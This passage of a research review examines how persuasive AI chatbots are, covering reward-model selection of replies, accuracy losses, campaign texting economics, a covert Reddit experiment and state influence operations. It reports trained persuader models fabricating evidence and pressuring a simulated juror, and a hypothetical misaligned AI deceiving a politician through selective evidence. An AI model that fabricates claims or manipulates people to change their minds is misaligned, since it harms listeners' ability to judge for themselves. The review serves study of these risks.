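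### How post-training for persuasion works

The researchers tried two kinds of post-training aimed at persuasion. The simpler one, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate examples. They trained the Llama models on 9,270 highly persuasive conversations, but this did not make the models more persuasive. One possible reason is that some of the conversations succeeded because the listener was easy to convince, so the models learned to copy ordinary arguments.

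The second method used a reward model, a separate AI system that predicts how well a reply will work:

1. People rate an issue, discuss it with GPT-4o and rate it again, which shows how far each conversation moved them.
2. The researchers train a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 such conversations, until it can read an unfinished conversation and predict the change in opinion. This copy is the reward model.
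3. In a new conversation, the persuading model drafts 12 replies to the listener's latest message, or 20 in the third experiment.
4. The reward model scores every draft, and the listener sees only the one with the highest score.
5. The listener answers, and the process repeats.

The reward model selects among the persuading model's drafts without changing the model itself, so the gain depends on how much the drafts differ. Drafts from commercial models tend to be similar, which may be why the reward model helped them less than it helped the Llama models. The drafts also all followed the same prompt, and the researchers expect larger gains from a system that can choose between strategies as well as wordings.

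A smaller experiment found the opposite ranking of methods. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) gave 835 Americans texts on ten political questions. Some texts came from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that the researchers had first trained on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused to write persuasively. Supervised fine-tuning on persuasive arguments then increased the model's persuasive effect by 0.30 of a standard deviation. A further stage, which trained the model to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments, added 0.03.

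These results conflict less than they seem. Training on conspiracy websites may have made the model a poor advocate, so fine-tuning had more room to improve it. The last stage of training also adjusted the model's parameters using ratings of short written arguments, while Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues selected replies during live conversations. In the smaller experiment, texts by GPT-4 moved people no more than a neutral text did, which is odd because a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points in the larger study. The larger study deserves more weight on which method works, though the question remains open for single texts.

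### Personal data adds little

Personalization made AI only slightly more persuasive in experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. It added 0.43 of a point on average, and no method added more than one point in any experiment. Many people expect AI to be far better at personalization than Cambridge Analytica, the consulting firm that became known after the 2016 Brexit referendum and US presidential election for claims that it could tailor political messages to individual voters. The researchers tested three methods: putting the participant's initial rating and written reasons into the prompt, fine-tuning models on conversations that included personal details, and giving those details to the reward model. The details included age, gender, education, party and political knowledge.

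This looks hard to square with the finding that GPT-4 benefited from knowing its opponent's age, sex and similar details. As Dalmiere and colleagues recount, GPT-4 with those details had 81.2 percent higher odds of persuading someone than a human debater without them. They converted this figure into standard deviations when planning their own experiment:

d = ln(1.812) × √3 / π ≈ 0.33

On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, that is about 8 points, nearly twenty times the effect in the larger study. But the comparison is between a machine with personal data and a human without it, so it cannot show how much the data alone contributed. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared machines with machines, so their estimate is better.

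Tailoring an argument to the reader helps little if the same argument works best on nearly everyone. A chatbot also gets information about its listener during the conversation, even without a profile. The study could not test an assistant that has months of a person's private conversations, which reveal far more than age and party do.

### More claims, and more false ones

Most of the methods that raised persuasiveness also raised claim density. Across the eight prompts, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points in persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the facts prompt, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. The researchers estimate that claim density accounts for 44 percent of the differences in persuasive effect between their conditions.

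The number of claims doesn't explain all of the gain in persuasiveness. The reward model made the Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 of a point each, those claims would explain about a third of a point. The rest must have come from something else the reward model changed, perhaps which claims the models made or when they made them.

Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Overall, the checking system rated 81 percent of claims as more accurate than not. But the facts prompt, despite its instruction to provide high-quality evidence, reduced the share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 percent for the March 2025 GPT-4o. That version was also about 13 points less accurate than the August 2024 version. The reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 points.

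These differences in accuracy are more trustworthy than the accuracy figures themselves. The ratings came from an AI system and correlated well (0.84) with those of two professional fact-checkers, but the professionals checked only 198 messages, all from one version of GPT-4o. GPT-4.5's accuracy under the facts prompt was 56 percent in one experiment and 72 percent in the next, so a single accuracy figure for any model means little.

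To estimate what someone could achieve by combining every method, the researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations likely to be most persuasive, based only on their settings. These moved people by 15.9 points on average, and those who had disagreed at the start by 26.1. They averaged 22.5 claims each, of which 30 percent, or six or seven, were inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim in the average conversation.

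The researchers told one Llama model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. They also found that inaccurate claims added no persuasive effect once they accounted for the total number of claims. This suggests that falsehoods are a byproduct of making many claims, perhaps because a model that keeps adding claims runs out of ones it can support. However, the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test of whether lying makes a model more persuasive.

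In the 2026 experiments comparing AI with human debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and that people felt they had learned as much from the false ones. Lying apparently neither helps nor hurts a persuader much, so listeners' reactions give developers no reason to keep their models honest.

Training can make this worse. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's parameters to make rewarded behavior more common. They had small open-weight Qwen models act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. Another AI model played the juror and gave its probability of convicting after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely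 the change in that probability:

reward = final probability − initial probability + a small bonus for correct formatting

Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which made invented facts easy to identify. Against a skeptical juror who started at 0.1, training increased the smaller model's average shift from 0.49 to 0.86. Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The trained models also fabricated more when selling houses or giving nutrition advice, which their training had not covered.

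Wei and colleagues then subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden tactic a prosecutor used, such as inventing evidence or pressuring the juror. This cut the use of those tactics by more than half, but training then improved persuasion by only about a quarter. The best compromise was to add examples of honest persuasion from a stronger model before the penalties began. Prosecutors trained to recognize fabricated evidence learned to spot it almost perfectly, but they used forbidden tactics about as often as before.

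No human took part, and the simulated juror was remarkably easy to convince. It started at 0.1, so the largest possible shift was 0.9. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much lying would persuade people, but it does show what happens when developers reward a model only for changing minds.

More persuasive AI systems are not always less accurate, though, and much depends on what a developer chooses to reward. Among the models with identical post-training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Supervised fine-tuning raised the Llama models' accuracy by 4.9 points without making them less persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

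### What a small open-weight model can do

The result for Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a good laptop, matters most for who holds this capability. Using the reward model to select its replies raised its persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report that this made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which took an estimated 50 times as much compute to train.

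This weakens the claim that persuasive power depends on compute. A company can refuse to let its own chatbot run a covert campaign, but it can't control a model running on someone else's computer. If modest resources are enough to build a highly persuasive model, the cost of training alone cannot support premise A4, that a few actors direct AI persuasion.

But the small model relied on a version of GPT-4o, which the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service as a reward model, to score a dozen drafts at every turn. Someone who wanted to avoid OpenAI would need an open-weight replacement, which the study did not test. The small model also matched only the older version of GPT-4o. The newer version, which had different post-training, reached 11.8 points. Companies can improve the post-training of their large models too, so a small model that matches an older product may still be less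 persuasive than the current one.

Data on what changes people's minds may be scarcer. Training the reward model required tens of thousands of conversations with opinion ratings from before and after. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that took part in both studies by Hackenburg's teams, does not share most of the transcripts from the 2026 experiments, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models. AI companies have far more conversations, but few of these include a measure of whether anyone changed their mind.

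Simulated listeners might remove this obstacle. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) built an environment in which one AI model is trained to persuade another that plays the person. After every turn, they read the simulated person's beliefs from the model's internal probabilities, so training can reward the moves that helped. This is much cheaper than paying participants, and almost anyone could train a capable persuader this way if what the model learns also works on people. But it may work only on other models, as the gullible juror suggests, in which case whoever can observe real people's reactions keeps the advantage.

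### Is there a ceiling?

Researchers and commentators disagree about how much more persuasive AI could become. Some expect a ceiling beyond which being cleverer would not make a persuader more effective. Others think current systems are far from any ceiling, or that people who expect one misunderstand how persuasion works.

Binder (2026) makes the second kind of argument in *Persuasion as Market Making*. The easiest way to get someone to do something, Binder argues, is to show them truthfully that it is in their interest. Two people may have few deals to offer each other, but someone who knows what a whole network of people want can arrange trades among them and keep a share of the benefit, much as a market maker in finance profits by buying from one person and selling to another. An AI system could keep track of more people and search through more possible trades than any human, so it would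 be superhumanly persuasive even if it never lied or played on anyone's emotions. Binder regards this as a lower bound on its persuasiveness, since manipulation could only add to it.

The main example is Lyndon Johnson, who as Democratic leader in the US Senate treated all 203 committee seats as potential trades. He arranged swaps that gave senators the assignments they wanted, and he gained great influence by doing so, even over many who disliked and distrusted him. Each senator was better off for accepting. Binder argues that each person who takes a good deal from an AI may similarly benefit, but that together they give it more power than any of them wanted it to have.

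The argument is plausible, but the experiments did not measure what it describes. Johnson changed what senators did by improving their options, whereas a participant who reads about tuition fees gets only reasons to agree. Small gains on an opinion scale therefore don't refute Binder's argument, but the argument gives no reason to expect larger gains there. It also assumes that the AI has something to trade. *Levels of superpersuasion*, a forum post, points out that intelligence alone cannot supply money, status or exciting company. Intelligence can supply good advice, which the post accepts might be a strong basis for influence.

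Another post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026), discusses trust in such advice. In its example, a politician's AI has been right many times and now falsely reports that a longtime adviser is disloyal. The AI presents evidence selectively, and the politician, who has learned to rely on it, sees no reason to check. The post argues that an AI probably could not make anyone believe that 1 + 1 = 3, but would not need to. The scenario is not evidence, and it assumes that no rival system exposes the lie. Still, experiments that pair strangers for one conversation cannot rule it out.

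The first argument for a ceiling on persuasion is diminishing returns. Each gain of 1.6 points requires ten times as much compute as the one before. In the 2026 experiments, persuasion also rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 40 claims to 80 would help only about as much as going from 10 to 20, and the reader would have to take in 40 more claims rather than 10. But persuasion still keeps rising on such a curve, so diminishing returns alone do not establish a ceiling.

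Apparent limits have also moved before. In an earlier study, larger models added little to the persuasive effect of single political messages. Bocconi University, describing that study, suggested that knowing the ceiling would help society prepare, but warned that conversation might shift it. Conversation did shift it in the 2025 experiments, where talking with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a message it had written. For GPT-4.5, conversation was 52 percent more persuasive.

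Existing attitudes are harder to change on some subjects than on others. In the 2026 experiments, 48 percent of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to different groups of humans. Preferences between Harris and Trump hardly changed, so any ceiling on persuasion may vary by subject. Limited attention also constrains persuasion, and does so more outside paid studies.

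In *Slightly super persuasion will do*, a forum debate, one participant reports the skeptical view that society notices new ways of gaining power and pushes back. Another suspects that evolution has already made humans very good at persuading one another, and notes that a model learning to persuade must wait much longer for feedback than one learning mathematics. The reply is that Lenin and Napoleon gained enormous power despite social resistance. But *Levels of superpersuasion* argues, about charismatic leaders generally, that picking out the few who succeeded is weak evidence that anyone could repeat their success reliably.

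Testing each new generation of models on the same issues, with the same prompts and similar participants, could help settle whether AI persuasion has a ceiling. Nobody has done this yet. The 2025 and 2026 experiments used different issues and models, so comparing their results doesn't reveal a trend. If the persuasive effect in such a test leveled off while models kept improving at other tasks, or if adding claims stopped making them more persuasive, that would suggest a ceiling. If the effect kept growing without more claims, or if models began to shift the views of committed partisans, that would count against one.

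Researchers would need to test Binder's argument differently, by tracking what people do. They could compare how often people accept deals from an AI and from a skilled human negotiator, and whether those people are later glad they accepted. To test the argument from trust, researchers could check whether people who have relied on an assistant for months are worse than new users at noticing when it leaves something out.

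## From persuading participants to shifting public opinion

The experiments measure what happens when someone sits through a persuasive conversation. Whether public opinion shifts also depends on how many people have such conversations (premise A2), and on how long the effects last and whether opponents reverse them (premise A3). A simple formula combines these:

net influence = audience × share who engage × effect per conversation × durability − what rivals undo

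Because the factors multiply, a chatbot that is twice as persuasive has no more effect overall if half as many people talk to it. Researchers know most about the effect per conversation, which may not be the factor that matters most. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that for digital content, the number of people exposed varies far more than the persuasiveness of each exposure.

### A campaign that texts a million voters

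Suppose a campaign texts a million voters about a ballot measure, and a chatbot talks to everyone who replies. The example rests on five assumptions:

- 1.7 percent of the voters reply, which Tadepalli gives as the rate one campaign reported in 2026.
- Everyone who replies moves by 13.9 points, the full effect AI had in the UK policy experiments.
- Opinions are spread evenly along the scale, so 139 people in every 1,000 cross the middle.
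- About 14 percent of the effect lasts, as it did five to ten months after those experiments.
- No rival campaign responds.

The lasting result is then:

1,000,000 × 0.017 × 0.139 × 0.14 ≈ 330 people

That is 0.03 percent of the voters the campaign texted. Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter most.

| Changed assumption | People moved, per million texted |
|---|---|
| None | 330 |
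| The texts go out just before the vote, and nothing fades | 2,360 |
| 10 percent reply | 1,950 |
| 0.9 percent reply | 175 |
| Only 15 percent of those who reply have a full conversation, and the rest do not move | 50 |
| The subject is a presidential race, with an effect of 2 points | 50 |

Timing makes the largest difference. A campaign can send its texts in the last week before a vote, so the effect only has to last until then. Permanently changing what the public thinks about immigration requires a lasting effect. The fading of persuasive effects is therefore a strong objection to the claim that AI will reshape public opinion, but a weak one to the claim that it could tip a close election.

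The assumption that everyone who replies gets the full effect is probably the most generous, since even someone who texts back "stop" counts as having replied. In the campaign Tadepalli describes, only 10 to 20 percent of those who responded kept talking to the chatbot for an hour or more. Shorter conversations may also persuade people, but participants in the experiments talked for a median of 14 minutes and were paid to do so.

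A real campaign came close to the example before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026. To support the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, a group called Defend Our Courts used a chatbot to text voters it had identified as undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reported that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded, or about 0.9 percent. If the chatbot had the full effect seen in the experiments and that effect did not fade, 10,000 conversations would have won over about 1,400 people. Taylor won by a wide margin, so the chatbot almost certainly did not decide the race.

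### What a persuaded voter costs

A campaign can spend more to reach more people, so the price of each persuaded voter matters too. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates that price for chatbots and for ordinary advertising. The researchers first ran two survey experiments with 10,417 people. In one, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for in-state tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points remained five weeks later, and the researchers used that figure as the lasting effect of both.

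They then adjusted the video's effect, because participants had to watch it and real viewers may look away. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the effect would survive in a YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip. The median answer was 14 percent (which has nothing to do with the 14 percent that lasted in the later UK experiments), and the answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent. The researchers chose 1 percent, which reduced 5 points to 0.05. At $50 per thousand views, the price that practitioners reported from the 2024 election, the calculation is:

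cost per persuaded voter = $0.05 per view ÷ 0.0005 = $100

For chatbots, they recruited people in three ways and divided the cost of each conversation by the full 5-point effect.

| Recruitment | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement on Meta's platforms, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Advertisement on Meta's platforms, offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

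The commonly quoted range is $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for chatbots, against $100 for traditional campaigning. But these figures do not show that chatbots are cheaper, because the calculation assumes that the advertisement keeps only 1 percent of its experimental effect while the chatbot keeps all of it. At the experts' median estimate of 14 percent, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot also kept 14 percent, it would cost between about $340 and $530. Google's data put the price of these advertisements at $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views, which would make them cheaper still.

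Some difference in the discounts is reasonable, since a person who types an answer is more attentive than one waiting for a video to end. But the study counted a conversation as soon as someone had made one statement. In the campaign that offered $1, 102 people made a first statement and only 73 made a second. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect. In the transcripts, survey participants seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came through Meta.

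Using the newer chatbots that beat campaign videos in the 2026 experiments might reduce the chatbot figures by about a third, if the same share of their effect lasted. That reduction is small compared with the uncertainty about how much of any effect survives outside a survey.

The study also shows that a campaign would quickly run out of willing listeners. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so persuading people there could yield at most about 5,500 votes. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advertisement offering $1, and 73 of them, fewer than one in a hundred, made at least two statements. If the same proportion held among 130 million people, roughly half of American adults, there would be about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. At the study's prices, this would cost only about $4 million. The estimate of votes may be too high, because a university ran the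 advertisements and people tend to respond more readily to universities.

### Advertisements and text messages in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns used AI far more to make advertisements than to hold conversations. Tadepalli cites at least $187 million in spending on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, about 90 percent of it by Republicans. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) describes uses ranging from replacing stock footage to a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. The $187 million is what campaigns paid to promote the advertisements, so it shows how widely they used AI but not how much more effective AI made the advertisements.

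Conversational campaigning was small but growing. NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* reported in the summer of 2026 that Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin chatbot, had worked with ten campaigns in 2025. Its target for 2026 was more than 100, and it had reached about half that. In most such campaigns, a person writes the first message and the AI takes over when a voter responds. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used chatbots to text voters even though he called himself "personally pretty against AI".

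The companies that sell these services give the most optimistic figures. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told NPR that 5 to 10 percent of people respond and that 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts. He also said that the firm had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. Both could be true if the firm texts each voter several times. Even so, fewer than 10 percent of people will probably respond to a campaign's first text.

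The technique could become less effective as campaigns use it more. A woman in Cleveland told NPR that she gets up to five political texts a day, and that they make her "super, super annoyed". Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, which helps Democrats with digital marketing, said that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. Rivals can therefore weaken a campaign without winning back the voters it persuaded, because each additional sender makes voters less likely to answer any of them.

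Opposing campaigns can also cancel each other's effects. In the experiments on candidates, the chatbots for opposing sides were roughly equally effective in Canada, so two campaigns that reached the same people with similar systems would probably produce little net movement. Rivals would cancel less of the effect where only one side has money, as may happen with a local ballot question, or where the two sides reach different voters. The two parties' use of AI also differed in 2026, when Republicans paid for most of the AI-made advertisements, while the text campaigns in Wisconsin and West Virginia supported a liberal judge and a Democrat.

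None of these reports describes a campaign that randomly chose which voters would get a chatbot and then compared how they voted. The field evidence therefore shows how many people engage with chatbots, but not how much the conversations persuade them.

### A covert test on Reddit

One group of researchers, from the University of Zurich, tested AI persuasion on people who had not signed up for a study. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and invite others to change it. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) recounts that they ran anonymous accounts with comments written by GPT-4o, which apparently changed people's minds more often than 98 percent of human users did. In an earlier test by OpenAI, contractors had rated GPT-4o's written arguments better than about 78 percent of human ones. The 98th and 78th percentiles are about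 1.3 standard deviations apart on a normal curve, though the Reddit test measured changed minds and OpenAI's measured ratings.

The result is partly better evidence than a survey, because nobody paid the forum's members to read the messages or told them that a machine had written them. But the forum still resembles a survey in that its members invite arguments against their own views. The same accounts might have changed few minds in the comments under a news article, where readers have not asked for a debate. Members who announced a change of mind may also have returned to their old views a month later.

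The members had not agreed to take part, and the accounts used false identities. One posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counselor, and a third as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. This was manipulation, because the identities gave the arguments an authority that readers could not check. It may also have harmed people outside the conversations, because anyone who learns of it has reason to doubt real survivors who write about an assault. The researchers abandoned the study after a backlash.

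Linch agrees that the test was unethical but argues that this makes it more realistic, because anyone who uses AI to seize power or defraud people will also lie. That is a fair point about what the result tells us, but it does not excuse what the researchers did. Researchers who follow the rules cannot test deception on people who have not consented, so deceptive persuasion may remain the least studied kind even though it worries people most.

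### Russian and Iranian operations

Governments that run covert campaigns don't ask for consent either, and their results have been mixed. OpenAI has published reports since 2024 on influence operations that used ChatGPT. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

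The operations that OpenAI described in October 2026 got further. According to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the Russian operators ran a fake research center in Latin America, staffed by local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents, and some of their claims spread widely enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names, but the operators' AI-written comments on social media attracted little attention.

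The more successful efforts reached people through institutions they already read or trusted, such as news outlets and a research center. AI made the documents and articles cheaper to produce, but the methods for getting people to read them were old. An official denial shows that a claim reached important people, but not that the public believed it. OpenAI also sees only what happens on its own services, so its reports miss operations that run an open-weight model on their own computers. That gap is a reason for caution but not evidence that successful hidden operations exist.

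### The skeptical case

Three writers who looked at this evidence in the autumn of 2026 doubted that AI's success in experiments would soon give it much influence over the public. Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that AI can change people's minds and that this has become very cheap. But Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and argues that it is harder to get people's attention or change views they already hold.

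Linch, writing for the research organization Forethought, defines persuasion broadly, to include capturing attention and building relationships. By that standard, Linch places current AI between an average person and an average professional, such as a salesperson or a diplomat. The experiments suggest the upper end of that range or higher, but Linch gives more weight to how little effect AI persuasion seems to be having in the world. Linch is moderately uncertain and notes that experiments may not show everything the models can do.

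Tadepalli goes furthest, concluding that persuasion in studies does not translate to the real world. Tadepalli argues that if AI messages had moved voters, Republicans should have beaten their polls, because they bought most of the AI-made advertisements. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Campaigns acknowledged that the advertisements had not been very effective. Tadepalli also cites the Midas Project, which found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to sell chips to China, but doubts that the accounts changed anybody's mind.

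Tadepalli's explanation is that studies are persuasion on "easy-mode", because participants volunteer their attention, may not hold their beliefs strongly, and treat the chatbot as a trusted source. PsyPost makes a related point about the cost study, whose participants knew they were talking to AI for scientific research and may have considered it neutral. The evidence on trust is less clear, however. In the same study, a chatbot that claimed to be human and one that admitted to being AI were equally persuasive, so the word "AI" alone did not seem to put people off. A chatbot that admits to working for a political party might still be less persuasive.

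### How much the skeptics' evidence shows

The failure of $187 million in advertising is good evidence that content doesn't persuade people just because it was made with AI, but it is poor evidence of how well a chatbot could persuade voters in conversation. In the experiments, AI did better than people largely by answering objections at length and making dozens of factual claims, and a 30-second video can do neither. A campaign that uses AI to replace stock footage gets a cheaper video, but there is little reason to expect a more persuasive one.

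The polls cannot settle the matter either. An election result reflects the economy, the candidates, turnout and thousands of other messages, and a polling error also reflects pollsters' mistakes about who would vote. Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. A poll taken in late October already includes any persuasion that worked in September, so only very late changes of mind would create a gap between the polls and the result. The likely effects are also much smaller than the polling error. In the favorable example above, texting a million voters just before the vote moved 0.24 percent of them, while the polls missed by four points.

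Most importantly, there was very little conversational persuasion to detect. Defend Our Courts and Vector Political together reported between 30,000 and 40,000 conversations. If the whole country had 100,000, and each had the full experimental effect on a policy question, about 13,900 people out of roughly 260 million adults would have changed sides. No national poll could detect a change that small.

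Skeptics could reasonably ask why campaigns hold so few of these conversations if the conversations work so well. This is partly because the services are new. Some candidates also hide their use of AI because they do not know how voters will react, which suggests that they see a political risk in it. But the main reason seems to be the one Simon gives: even when a campaign sends more than a million texts, about 99 in 100 people do not answer.

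The evidence therefore supports Simon's argument about attention better than Tadepalli's conclusion that persuasion in studies does not carry over. Low response rates are direct evidence against A2 for campaigns that contact people uninvited. The field evidence cannot show whether AI is as persuasive as it was in the experiments once somebody engages. Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of the argument about reach. They note that platforms can keep automated accounts out by verifying their users, and that AI does not obviously remove the old limits of scarce attention and existing attitudes.

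### Voters who ask a chatbot themselves

The problem of attention largely disappears when voters start the conversation. States United's *AI and Elections* cites a 2026 Pew survey in which about half of American adults used AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024. Fewer use them for politics, and the estimates depend on the question:

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | 13 percent use chatbots for getting news |
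| Verasight, April 2026 | 1,000 US adults | About 56 percent never use them to learn about politics |
| Change Research, May 2026 | 1,892 registered voters | 15 percent plan to seek political information from them |
| Pew, October 2026 | 5,273 US adults | 8 percent use them for information about the 2026 elections |

The first survey comes from Pew Research Center (2026), the second from Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) and the third from Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*. The October figure, reported in *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), is the lowest and the most useful here because it covers what people were doing three weeks before the vote. The most common uses included looking up candidates' positions and checking facts.

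Eight percent of adults is about 21 million people. In a group of a million adults, 80,000 would be asking about the election, compared with the 17,000 who would reply to the campaign's texts. No campaign has to pay to recruit those 80,000, who are asking because they want an answer.

Most people who discuss politics with chatbots are not asking whom to vote for. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* analyzed data Anthropic released on conversations from April and May 2026. Politics made up about half a percent of American conversations, roughly the same as home furnishing. Nearly half of the political conversations produced an explanation, and only 3 percent ended in advice or a recommendation. In Verasight's survey, 63 percent of adults said they would not be comfortable letting a chatbot help them choose a candidate.

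Elections lead people to ask AI chatbots about politics more often. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that held them later. The primaries raised the share of conversations that were political by about 0.1 percentage points, a relative increase of 20 percent. Only two of 210 topics rose more than politics in the May states, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The data covers one company's users, who may differ from the country as a whole.

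Some voters do get a recommendation from AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who asked Claude how to vote for mayor to help stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt. Claude advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a City Council member. The voter had chosen the goal and asked for a strategy, which is different from a campaign changing someone's mind. But the answer still favored one Democrat over another, and many voters with the same goal could have received the same advice.

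Chatbots can also help people vote with better information, or mislead them without anyone intending it. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters a chatbot that drew on the official guide to the state's 2024 ballot measures, and others an ordinary digital guide. The chatbot improved voters' ability to answer in-depth questions. General-purpose chatbots are less reliable. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that they have given wrong facts about voting and recommended candidates.

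Campaigns have noticed this audience and are trying to influence chatbots' answers indirectly. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study that recommended campaigns explain their candidates' positions on specific issues more clearly online, since chatbots draw on campaign websites and often cite YouTube interviews. A campaign that succeeds can reach voters who would have ignored its texts, but its rivals can do the same, and the chatbot may combine material from competing campaigns.

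Advice that helps each voter pursue their own goals will push people in different directions, so much of its effect on the total vote will cancel out. It would shift public opinion only if the answers leaned the same way for many people, either because of training errors or because an owner wanted them to. If 80,000 people were persuaded as strongly as participants in the experiments, about 11,100 of them would cross the midpoint. A hidden slant would probably have a much smaller effect. If it had a tenth of the effect, roughly the ratio in the eight-week stealth experiment, it would move about 1,100 people in every million adults. That is more than three times the lasting effect of the text campaign, but less than half of its immediate effect.

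The comparison is rough because the stealth experiment used a different scale and different subjects. The effect of a slanted assistant might also fade. But people who return to it every week would encounter the same slant each time, and researchers don't yet know whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

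## What power concentration means and who controls chips, compute and models

A slant in one popular chatbot would matter less if people used dozens of chatbots that leaned in different directions. That choice depends on who controls the chips, data centers and models. Premise B1 is that few actors control these inputs, and premise B2 is that competition does not erode their lead. These premises about markets do not by themselves establish the argument's conclusion about power, because a firm can dominate a market without having much power over the people outside it.

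### Market concentration, economic power and political power

Market concentration is how much of a market a few firms hold. Economic power is the ability to change what other people pay, earn or can buy, for instance by raising a price or refusing to sell. Political power is the ability to make, enforce or block rules that bind everyone, including people who never chose to deal with the rule-maker.

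Market share, economic power and political power often go together, but they don't have to. A company with 90 percent of a market has little economic power if a newcomer could copy its product within a month. Gallium, a metal that chipmakers need, shows the difference between economic and political power. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary supply. Chinese refiners held this market share, but the government decided who could buy from them. It began requiring export licenses for gallium in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024.

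Companies can also make something like rules through their contracts and technical choices. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, calls this "private governance" when it sets socially important conditions that the people affected can hardly negotiate. Marciniak thinks the danger is greatest when the service matters to economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can effectively review them. Size is not one of these criteria, so a very large supplier with published rules and a working appeals process would worry Marciniak less than a smaller one with neither.

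### A definition in three parts

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favors, even when others resist. They call a concentration of power extreme only if it meets three conditions:

1. AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power.
2. That actor uses the power to severely disempower a majority of people.
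3. The disempowerment becomes entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

An actor could meet the first condition by having better models or more chips, or by combining ordinary AI with an existing advantage, such as a large security service. Disempowerment can be political, economic or military, or it can come from controlling what people can find out. Entrenchment is the least familiar condition. Rulers have always depended on generals, officials and soldiers, who might refuse an order, and chief executives have depended on boards and senior managers. If AI systems did that work loyally, those people could no longer restrain a leader by refusing. Values built into the systems might also outlast the leader who chose them.

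The chip designer Nvidia is a dominant but regulated firm. It has a great deal of economic power, but it has not disempowered a majority of people, and governments still overrule it. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to Nvidia chips in foreign data centers, and Nvidia could not block the decision despite its market share. Nvidia's case would be different if it captured its regulators, or if governments could not function without its products. The firm's size therefore matters less here than its regulators' independence.

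A state with a temporary lead is harder to classify. Suppose that one country's AI is a year ahead and its rivals are certain to catch up. If the country only grows richer during that year, it does not meet the third condition. But a temporary lead can have lasting results. The government could spend the year disabling its rivals' defenses or building a surveillance system that no opposition could survive, and the losers might not recover what they had lost even after the technical advantage disappeared.

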